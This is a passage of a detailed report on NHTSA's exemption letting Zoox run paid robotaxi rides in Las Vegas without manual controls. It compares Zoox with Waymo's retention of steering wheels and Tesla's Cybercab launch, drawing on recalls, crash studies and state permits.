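This is a strong argument about how NHTSA should regulate the industry over the long term, but a weaker reason to refuse Zoox. Congress created an exemption for vehicles that are at least as safe as compliant ones, and it capped how many could be exempted. NHTSA is also revising all eight standards, as Sidley notes, so it is not relying on exemptions alone. But those revisions remove obstacles to cars without manual controls, and the enforceable standards for automated vehicles that the unions also wanted will take longer.

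The Transportation Trades Department also raised several safety concerns:

- **Escape:** Passengers might not be able to get out after a crash or a system failure.
- **Operating limits:** The petition did not give enough detail about the places, weather and traffic in which the car could drive safely.
- **Cybersecurity:** Someone might gain access to the car's software or remote connections and interfere with its controls.

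Manual controls would not help passengers open a door to escape, but they might let someone move a stranded car out of danger. Zoox had given NHTSA a rescue sheet and an emergency response guide in January, so the agency at least had information about how emergency crews would deal with the car.

The cybersecurity objection depends on which car NHTSA uses for comparison. The federation used human-driven vehicles, and compared with them, the Zoox robotaxi's dependence on software and remote connections is an additional risk. But the law refers to nonexempt vehicles, which include Waymo's cars, and those also depend on software. If NHTSA may compare the Zoox robotaxi with a car like Waymo's, much of the objection applies equally to both.

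The federation listed the conditions it wanted if NHTSA approved the petition anyway. Several of them resemble those the agency later imposed.

### The conditions

Claims Journal and Baker Donelson describe these main conditions:

- **Number:** Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.
- **Ownership:** It may not sell any of the vehicles to the public.
- **Remote staff:** Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
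- **Location:** Zoox must publish maps of the areas where the cars operate.
- **Weather and children:** The cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- **Incidents:** Zoox must report crashes and other incidents within set periods, and supply crash data, video and police reports.
- **Monthly reports:** These must cover events such as disengagements of the ADS, lane departures and traffic citations.
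- **New versions:** Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- **Emergency stop:** NHTSA can order the whole fleet off the road if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA set the limit at 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in total. Transport Topics used the total in its headline, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Motor1's subtitle mentioned a "2,500-vehicle exemption", although the article itself gave the figure as an annual one. The cap is unlikely to restrict Zoox at first, because the company had only 105 vehicles in July 2026.

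Several of the conditions address concerns raised by the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of unions, which wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its cars at all times. The ban on sales and the permanent remote staff largely meet that demand, and Zoox had already planned to own and run the fleet itself. The federation asked for data on malfunctions and remote interventions, which the monthly and incident reports should at least partly provide. It also wanted NHTSA to ban Zoox from marketing the vehicles to public transit agencies, but neither Claims Journal nor Baker Donelson lists such a ban among the conditions.

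NHTSA sets the detailed terms in Operational Authorizations, and a permanent condition in the grant requires the fleet to comply with them. Under its guidance, NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant so the company can start work immediately. If the company later wants to operate in a new place or add a capability, it asks for a modified authorization.

NHTSA had rarely attached terms to this type of exemption, and when it did, the terms stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Fixed terms suit a car with an unusual headlamp, but an ADS may start on slow streets in one neighborhood and later drive across a whole city. Under fixed terms, NHTSA would have to anticipate every later stage before approving the first, or make the company start again with a new petition. The new method lets NHTSA assess what the car can do now.

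The disadvantage is that the public has less say over later changes. NHTSA must invite comments on the original petition and has promised to put each new authorization in the public file, but its description of the process does not include a new comment period whenever an authorization changes. The 120 people and groups who commented in spring 2026 may have had their main opportunity while Zoox's service was still far below its eventual size. Anyone can still petition NHTSA to modify or end the exemption.

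NHTSA can change an authorization more easily than it can cancel the exemption itself. According to Baker Donelson, the agency can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. To terminate the exemption, it must publish a notice and find either that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. So if the cars began to drive dangerously, NHTSA would probably restrict or suspend the authorization first.

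The two-year term limits how long Zoox can build cars under the exemption, but those cars don't have to leave the road when it ends in July 2028. According to NHTSA's guidance, the terms of the grant apply to each vehicle for its whole life. If Zoox properly applies for renewal at least 60 days before the term ends (by 1 June 2028), the exemption stays in force until NHTSA decides.

### Cars that Zoox had already built

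The old wording of NHTSA's regulations could also have delayed paid rides. It limited a Part 555 exemption to vehicles built on or after the date the exemption took effect, so a commercial exemption would not have covered the fleet Zoox had already been running under the demonstration permit.

NHTSA removed this restriction on 31 July 2026, the day the Zoox exemption took effect. It used an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. NHTSA said the change brought its regulations into line with the law, which already let its administrator decide which vehicles an exemption covers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, asked for more time to respond, and the agency extended the comment period by 30 days.

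Under NHTSA's guidance, an exemption still generally applies to cars built from its effective date onward, but the administrator can now choose to include earlier ones. As Sidley explains, a company can therefore start production before it has an exemption, and can move vehicles from a demonstration exemption to a commercial one. The company takes the financial risk because NHTSA may still refuse, but refusing may be harder for the agency once a factory has finished several hundred cars.

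The timing mattered to Zoox because its demonstration permit was days from expiring and it planned to start charging fares soon afterwards. Without the new rule, Zoox would have needed newly built cars for the paid service and an extension of the demonstration permit to keep running its existing fleet for free.

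## Zoox's vehicle and its paid service in Las Vegas

The Zoox robotaxi is a boxy electric car with two facing benches that seat four passengers and no fixed front or back. Zoox could lay it out this way because no human would drive it. The layout suits crowded streets, but nobody on board can take over if the software or machinery fails.

### The design and what it costs

Without a driver's seat, the whole cabin is free for passengers, and four people can talk face to face. However, one bench always travels backward, and a group of five needs a second car. According to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026), cameras in the cabin check that the car is clean before the next ride, and the system alerts riders who leave a phone behind. A taxi driver would normally do both jobs, and without one, passengers have to accept cameras in the cabin.

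The car can travel in either direction, so it can leave a dead end without turning around. Zoox says this could make its fleet more efficient, according to eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*. The two-way layout also complicated the car's certification.

In 2020, Zoox planned to use four-wheel steering, according to VentureBeat (2020). A car that steers with both axles can generally turn in less space. It can also steer with its leading wheels in either direction of travel, which matters more for Zoox than for an ordinary carmaker. But it has more steering parts that can fail.

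EV Magazine's *Zoox Robotaxi is Expanding in Las Vegas and San Francisco* compares the doors to those of a subway train. They slide, so they cannot swing into a passing cyclist, and they open only on the safest side of the street, so passengers should not have to step into traffic. But passengers depend on the car to choose the side and open the door, which is one reason transport unions asked NHTSA how people would get out after a system failure.

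The 2020 plans also included cameras and four lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light. Each lidar would cover 270 degrees, so an average of three would cover any given direction. If one failed, the others could probably still cover its side. VentureBeat also listed two power trains and two batteries. Duplicate parts add cost and weight, but Zoox needs them more than most manufacturers because its car has no human driver to take over if a part fails.

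Zoox says in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, an article CleanTechnica reprinted in 2026, that it approaches its sensor-clearing system like a conventional wiper system. So although the exemption frees Zoox from the wiper rule, the company still claims to serve the rule's purpose.

The lack of controls also makes the car harder to test. Waymo drove millions of miles with a human ready to take over before it ran cars without one. Zoox cannot do this in its robotaxi, so it first tests new software in conventional cars fitted with its driving system, with a human driver watching. In 2020 these were Toyota Highlander SUVs. Zoox can learn a lot about the software from these cars, but they lack the robotaxi's body and two-way layout.

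### What happens when a car gets stuck

When a Zoox robotaxi cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request for help to the company's remote staff, called TeleGuidance tacticians. They do not drive the car, but they might approve a route or suggest another one. The car then determines how to carry out the maneuver. The robotaxi at the June 2026 fire scene reversed with this kind of guidance.

This method works only if the car can still move and communicate. When an adapted car stalls in the road, an employee can get in and drive it away. Nobody can do that with a Zoox robotaxi, so one that has completely broken down presumably has to be towed or loaded onto a truck.

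The backup systems should make this rare. Zoox says it plans how the car reaches a safe state after a fault, and that some safety-critical functions keep working. But a "safe" state may only mean that the car has stopped, which can protect its passengers while blocking a lane that a fire engine needs.

### From free rides to fares

Zoox opened its Las Vegas service to the public in September 2025 with free trips of up to about three miles. The company said then that it would eventually charge prices comparable to those of taxis, Uber and Lyft, according to TribLive.

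On 5 August 2026, six days after NHTSA announced the exemption, Zoox said it would start charging for rides on 10 August. Each fare combines a base fare, a charge for distance and a charge for time. Passengers see extra fees for destinations such as the airport before they book.

Zoox compared its prices to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing services. According to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026), that tier typically costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride. If a standard ride costs $15, a Zoox ride would cost about $18 to $21.

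Zoox would not give more detail about its rates, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). So outsiders can compare the prices of individual trips but not the price per mile. *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, a post on the travel blog Las Vegas Then and Now whose writer had taken several rides, called the prices "a hair higher than Uber".

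KTNV, a local television station, reported that Zoox sets the fare before the ride begins, based on the best available route. If the car takes a longer route, the passenger does not pay more. This rule makes sense for a robotaxi, because passengers would otherwise pay for detours caused by cautious programming or software errors.

Zoox started charging as planned. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, published the week of the launch, reported that the company was charging passengers who hailed a robotaxi in Las Vegas.

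### Where the cars go

At first, the paid service was concentrated on the Strip, the city's main resort corridor. On the afternoon of 30 July, while rides were still free, at least a couple of people were waiting at most stops. Funk and O'Neil (2026) reported in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* that one passenger liked the ride but found it hard to plan because the projected wait kept changing.

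On 3 September, Zoox began carrying passengers between the Strip and Harry Reid International Airport, its first airport service. Electronics360's *Zoox robotaxi deployment begins in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that the cars pick up and drop off passengers at the terminals. The airport probably matters more to the business than its share of the service area suggests, because many visitors need a ride there and would otherwise pay for a taxi.

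Zoox first expanded beyond the resort corridor on 12 November, when it added Downtown Las Vegas and the Arts District. The cars now ran from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, according to Focal News' *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). Zoox also introduced an updated car with a lighter interior. The company did not immediately say how many cars would serve the new districts or whether fares there would differ.

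By late November, Las Vegas was still the only city where Zoox was known to charge. In *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, Hall (2026) described the Las Vegas service as "now-paid" on 25 November, while San Francisco still had an early rider program. In Santa Monica, which Zoox had just added, only employees and their families and friends could ride. The company planned to open a waiting list for the Los Angeles area in 2027.

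### State permits in Nevada and California

In 2020, long before it could charge for rides, Zoox had a permit from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers in self-driving cars. It was still using adapted cars at the time.

In late July 2026, Zoox was still seeking the further state approval it needed to charge fares, according to Smart Cities Dive. InsideEVs later reported that Zoox had permission to charge in Nevada but not in California. The Nevada approval therefore seems to have come around the time of the federal exemption, and it explains why paid service began in Las Vegas rather than in Zoox's home state.

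Zoox still needs a driverless deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles and a deployment permit from the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge for rides in California. Tolomia reported on 30 July that Zoox had neither. The early rider program that Hall described in November suggests that this had not changed.

Zoox has a renewable pilot permit in California that runs until 21 December 2027. The California Public Utilities Commission (2025) adapted its usual rules for this permit. For example, it waived, for the duration of the pilot program, a requirement that every driver be an employee of the carrier. It also exempted the robotaxi from parts of its vehicle rules because the car lacks certain equipment.

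The federal exemption should make the deployment permits easier to get, because Zoox no longer has to defend its disputed self-certification. But the state can still decide for itself whether the service is ready.

### Recalls and collisions

Zoox's July 2026 recall of its driving software was its fourth recall in roughly 13 months, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026). Zoox labeled its December 2025 recall 25-04 and the July one 26-01, which would make five since the start of 2025.

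Zoox owns the whole fleet, so it handles a recall of this kind by installing new software and reporting the defect to NHTSA, without taking the cars back to a workshop. The number of recalls is a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are, because a company that reports faults readily will have more of them, and the details of each recall are more useful.

The December 2025 recall began with a wide right turn. On 26 August, a robotaxi crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its records and by 5 December had found 62 cases in which its vehicles had unnecessarily crossed a lane line at or near an intersection. It identified several causes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025):

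- The software mislabeled double-parked vehicles.
- The route changed unexpectedly.
- The car made a poor attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic.

None of the cases led to a collision. Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November and finished updating its vehicles on 19 December, almost four months after the first event. The recall covered 332 vehicles, more than the 105 in July 2026, because it included test cars with human drivers as well as robotaxis.

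Zoox responded faster to the incident at a fire scene on 20 June 2026. It told NHTSA five days later, and on 15 July it released software that better detects heavy smoke. In the meantime, it strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. Zoox found no injuries or similar incidents, but the faulty software had been on the road since 23 April.

The speed may have differed partly because the lane crossings had several causes that Zoox needed time to find, whereas the smoke problem was a single, obvious failure. The smoke problem also came when regulators were paying close attention to emergencies.

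The Next Web reported that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. Dividing this count by the 3 million miles that Zoox's robotaxis had driven by August would give a misleading crash rate, because the count ends months earlier and may include test cars whose miles are not in the total. The count also does not show who caused each crash or how serious it was.

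### NHTSA's letter on first responders

In the open letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, warned developers that the agency had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

A car that stops across a fire station's exit or drives over a hose can put people in danger without hitting anyone. Human drivers also get in the way, but a firefighter can usually wave them on or shout at them to back up. With a Zoox robotaxi, the car has to respond correctly to the signal, or a remote worker has to help.

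Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before NHTSA's letter, so the letter did not trigger the decision. However, Zoox had been discussing the fire scene with NHTSA since late June and may have known what the agency wanted. Some coverage linked the recall to the letter. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) mentioned the recall alongside NHTSA's call for better behavior in emergencies, and The Next Web noted that it followed the agency's demand for fixes.

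The letter applied to the whole industry, including companies whose cars have steering wheels. An open letter does not create a new legal duty, but a company that ignores the warning risks a defect investigation or a recall.

### The safety case

In the week it began charging for rides, Zoox published its safety case framework, which explains how it decides that its cars are safe enough to run. Nobody can supervise the robotaxi from inside, so Zoox relied less on long road trials than Waymo did and more on simulation and analysis, which gave it a particular reason to publish the framework.

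The framework centers on an estimate of how many miles the cars would drive for each harmful event. Zoox makes separate estimates for collisions, injuries and deaths, and counts harm to anyone involved in a collision, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

Zoox adds up the risks from three sources: the driving software, the vehicle's hardware, and the fleet's support operations, including staff and procedures. As an invented example, suppose that in every million miles the software would cause 1 collision, the hardware 0.25 and support operations 0.25. The total would be 1.5 collisions per million miles. Using the total prevents the company from approving a car based on its software alone and ignoring other risks, such as mistakes by remote staff.

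Zoox estimates the software's part by searching simulated situations for those in which a crash is most likely, then weighting the results by how often its fleet encounters such situations. The weighting is essential because the search finds far more crashes than ordinary driving would produce. Zoox also replays recorded drives through new software and stages difficult situations on closed courses. A separate collision checker in the car, with its own perception software, can intervene if it classifies a planned path as unsafe.

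Zoox compares the total with human driving, using federal crash and mileage data adjusted for the speeds of the roads where its cars operate. This is fairer than a national average, since a robotaxi on city streets faces different risks from a driver on a rural highway. Before Zoox makes any safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or operations, the updated estimate must meet a target that the company describes as "significantly safer" than human drivers.

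Some dangers are so rare that they barely affect the estimate, so Zoox tests them separately in simulation, where the car must avoid collisions at least as well as an ordinary human driver. This is a sound precaution because a car with an excellent average could still handle a child running into the road badly.

Outsiders can examine this reasoning and much of the public data behind the human benchmark, but they cannot check the conclusion because Zoox does not say how much safer it means by "significantly" or what figure its fleet currently achieves. Axios also pointed out that the framework is not an independent certification.

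Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, had complained in July that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plans. The framework addresses part of that complaint by explaining the method, but it does not include the results.

Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence is plausible for minor collisions, which are common enough to compare with a forecast, but much less convincing for deaths. US traffic kills very roughly one person per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would probably also cover 3 million miles without a death.

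The main estimate also leaves out most of what Morrison's letter was about. A robotaxi that delays a fire engine without causing a collision would not lower the score. Zoox says it tracks near misses, traffic rules and operational safety separately, but its article gives no targets or results for those measures either.

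## Waymo's choice to keep the steering wheel

Waymo never needed an exemption like Zoox's because, as Transport Topics noted, its current cars have steering wheels and pedals. Waymo could charge fares as soon as a state allowed it to. Its engineers had built a car without manual controls years before Zoox did, but they abandoned it.

### The car that Waymo gave up

The Firefly was a prototype from 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project. It had no steering wheel or pedals, according to X, Alphabet's research lab. In 2015, about ten years before Zoox opened its service to the public, a Firefly carried Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, through Austin. Waymo (2017) called this the world's first truly self-driving ride on public roads.

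Waymo retired its 50 Fireflies in June 2017 and turned to a growing fleet of 600 Chrysler Pacifica minivans (WRAL TechWire, 2017). Waymo said it made the change because mass-produced vehicles would bring the technology to more people more quickly. The Firefly also had a top speed of 25 mph (Fortune, 2017), so even a perfect driving system could have used it only on slow streets.

Federal law may also have influenced the choice, although Waymo's stated reasons were speed and scale. In early 2016 NHTSA refused to interpret the brake pedal rule as allowing Google to omit the pedal. Later that year Google's engineers were working with Fiat Chrysler on the minivan, which went from the start of the program to full assembly in half a year, according to Waymo (2016).

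Unlike Waymo, General Motors asked NHTSA in January 2018 to exempt the automated vehicles it planned to deploy in a ride-sharing fleet in 2019. Waymo launched a limited service in December 2018, when NHTSA had still not declared GM's petition complete, Automotive Fleet reported.

### Where "retrofitted" fits

The Jaguar I-Pace and the Pacifica both kept their factory-installed steering wheels and pedals, according to Digital Trends. The word "retrofitted", which suggests that Waymo buys a finished car and adds sensors and computers, is a fair description of the I-Pace, an electric SUV that Jaguar also sold to ordinary drivers. It fits the Pacifica less well, because Waymo and Fiat Chrysler engineers worked out the modifications together before production began.

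Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds a newer van for Waymo called the Ojai. Like the Zoox robotaxi, the Ojai was a ride-hailing vehicle from the start, but it has manual controls, so it needs no exemption from the rules that require them. Waymo also has an agreement with Hyundai, announced in 2024, to use the Ioniq 5, a mass-market electric car.

Keeping the controls spared Waymo a federal wait, but the new model still needed state approval. California's Department of Motor Vehicles authorized Waymo to deploy the Ojai on 21 November 2025, according to a Waymo filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The commission approved an updated passenger safety plan covering the van almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

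### What Waymo gains from the controls

Keeping the steering wheel mainly saved Waymo time. It could gain experience and sell rides while Zoox was still arguing with NHTSA over its cars' lack of pedals. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024, while Zoox's robotaxis had driven 3 million by August 2026. The law explains only part of this gap, since Waymo's project also began earlier.

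Waymo also has no federal limit on its fleet, though this has probably mattered less so far. Its recall filings covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, an increase of about 1,400 in a year. The first figure included only one generation of its driving system, and Waymo may have retired some cars in between. Still, that growth would have fit within the 2,500 vehicles a year that Zoox's exemption allows. The exemption's limits would matter more to a company that wanted to add many thousands of cars a year or could not plan a factory around a two-year exemption.

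Waymo also avoids the conditions that NHTSA attached to Zoox's exemption. With Waymo, the agency has to rely mainly on its general powers over safety defects.

Finally, a stranded Waymo is easier to recover than a Zoox robotaxi because an employee can drive it away if it still works mechanically. But the employee has to reach the car first, so the controls do not help at the moment the software makes a mistake.

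### What the controls cost

At NHTSA's estimate of $995 per vehicle, the unused steering controls in all 4,488 vehicles in the November 2026 recalls would cost roughly $4.5 million, a small price for charging fares years earlier.

The space lost by keeping the driver's seat and controls matters more. Waymo keeps passengers out of the driver's seat, so a five-seat Jaguar carries four people. The Zoox robotaxi also carries four, but has no empty driver's seat, dashboard or steering wheel taking up room.

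Waymo also depends on other companies for its vehicles. Jaguar has stopped making the I-Pace, so Waymo needed new models. For each new model, Waymo has to fit its driving system to a different body and get state approval again.

The Ojai also carries a political risk because its manufacturer is Chinese. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese automated driving software and Chinese equipment that connects cars to outside networks. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Waymo supplies its own driving system, which should help with the software restrictions, but a stricter rule could still cut off its supply of vans. The agreement with Hyundai gives Waymo another source of vehicles if that happens.

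Zoox avoids this dependence by building its own vehicle, but it has to pay for the design and the factory. For a company that mainly develops driving software, buying vehicles seems the better choice until it needs a cabin that no carmaker will supply.

### Whether Waymo wants to remove them

Waymo has wanted the option to leave out the steering wheel for years. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Waymo urged NHTSA in a letter that year to "move promptly to remove barriers while ensuring safety". Waymo asked the agency to start with the standards written for cars with a human driver and to deal with unusual seating arrangements later. That order would have suited a fairly conventional car without a steering wheel better than a cabin like Zoox's.

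But Waymo does not appear to have applied for an exemption like Zoox's. Google asked NHTSA to interpret the existing rules in 2015, and Waymo asked for new ones in the 2019 letter.

Waymo can wait because it is already selling rides. NHTSA's proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement was still pending on 30 July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). If NHTSA completes that change and its revisions to the other standards, Waymo could leave out the manual controls without an exemption, which limits the number of vehicles and must be renewed every two years.

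### How often Waymo's cars crash

The strongest recent independent evidence on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that were serious enough to report to the police.

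Robotaxi companies reported many minor incidents that human drivers would not have reported, so a raw count of reports would have made Waymo look much worse than it was.

The researchers therefore began with 1,692 federal reports covering all companies. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then excluded those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. If at least two of the three researchers did not agree, they settled the case by discussion. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which worked against Waymo.

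This left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The researchers compared them with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas. They excluded freeway crashes because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study.

| Area | Waymo miles, in millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
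| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The overall difference is too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes. It also does not depend on Waymo having driven mostly in Phoenix, because weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67%. The Austin result means little because it is based on two crashes.

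The comparison areas are less exact. The San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the roads. They also relied on Waymo's own mileage figures.

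Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because some of its cars were empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo, so fewer people could get hurt. The lower rate benefits the public, but it does not show that a passenger is 81% less likely to be injured.

The study cannot show whether the cars prevent deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but average human drivers covering 50 million miles in the same areas would have been involved in only about one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites a more recent claim that Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure comes from Waymo itself.

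The steering wheel did not contribute to these results, because nobody was using it. The results apply only to Waymo's driving system in the places where it operated, so they do not show that Zoox or Tesla is equally safe. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

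### School buses

Cars with a low crash rate can still repeatedly make dangerous mistakes that don't cause crashes. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release on 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

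Waymo corrected the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 related citations and no collisions. Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

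But the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correcting the driving software alone would not prevent violations caused by human errors like this one.

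Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's school district had reported thousands of such violations during the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. These figures do not show that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers, because nobody has published how often the cars encountered a stopped bus.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six, while Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March.

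NHTSA had already opened a separate investigation in January, after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

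In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem continued, with Rivers reporting eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury, but construction workers in a closed lane have little protection if a car drives in.

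California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A Waymo car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets. It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

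The IIHS study excluded freeways, so its favorable results don't cover Waymo's freeway service. The ban also shows how much power a state has over a car that needs no federal exemption. California changed Waymo's permit without having to challenge the car's compliance with federal standards.

Later in November Waymo announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other concerned the problem with closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for that problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

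## Tesla's Cybercab and the decision not to ask for an exemption

Tesla was already selling robotaxi rides in the Model Y, an SUV with a steering wheel and pedals, and could have kept to cars with manual controls, as Waymo did. But it built the Cybercab without them and certified the car itself, without applying for the kind of commercial exemption that Zoox had waited eleven months to get. Tesla opened its Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026.

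### A two-seat car that drives by camera

The Cybercab is an electric car with butterfly doors and one bench seat for two passengers. Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026) describes a large touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard and a trunk with room for luggage and scooters. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so its passengers cannot take over in an emergency.

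A group of three cannot use a Cybercab, so Tesla offers both the Cybercab and the Model Y through the same app. Which car arrives depends on the size of the group and the cars available, and at launch riders could not request a Cybercab. Tesla also bars children under 13, according to TechRadar.

The Cybercab relies on cameras to see the road, while Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar (Condon, *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*, 2026). Leaving these sensors out presumably makes the car cheaper to build, and Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026) gave an expected cost of under $30,000. But if glare or fog keeps the cameras from seeing the road, the car has no other kind of sensor to fall back on. NHTSA is investigating the role of Tesla's driving software in several crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The Cybercab runs very similar software, according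 to Electrek.

No federal standard specifies which sensors a robotaxi must have, so Tesla's choice of cameras affects how safely the Cybercab drives but not whether Tesla could lawfully certify it.

### From the unveiling to Austin

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, unveiled 20 Cybercabs in October 2024, after postponing the event from August for a design change. He promised that people would be able to buy a Cybercab and earn money by running it as a taxi when they weren't using it. He argued that a car that drove itself might get five or ten times as much use as an ordinary one, and be worth that much more (Fortune, 2024). Unlike Zoox, which keeps its whole fleet, Tesla plans to sell the car.

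Tesla planned to begin volume production at its Texas factory in April 2026. By 1 July it was testing Cybercabs without steering wheels in Austin, according to *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026). The federal exception for testing probably covered these drives, but to run a commercial service Tesla needed a valid certificate or an exemption by September.

On 3 September Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin and held an event for invited guests. Musk did not attend, and TechRadar cited reports that only a handful of Tesla influencers were there, some of whom took the first rides.

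### Whether the first riders paid

The length of Zoox's lead depends on when a Cybercab passenger first paid a fare, and reports from the week of the launch disagree:

- CarScoops' *Tesla Offers Rides In A Car With No Wheel Or Pedals* reported that Tesla "quietly started charging" on 3 September.
- Basenor's *Tesla Cybercab Is Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, put the invitation-only event on 3 September and the first paid public rides on 4 September.
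- Burnett (2026), in *The Tesla Cybercab is taking paid rides in Texas*, also had the car taking paid rides by 4 September.
- Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, wrote on 4 September that Tesla had not said when it would start charging.

NHTSA said that Tesla began "commercial deployment" on 3 September, but did not mention fares. A company can start a commercial service without charging fares at first, so the phrase does not show whether Tesla was charging riders.

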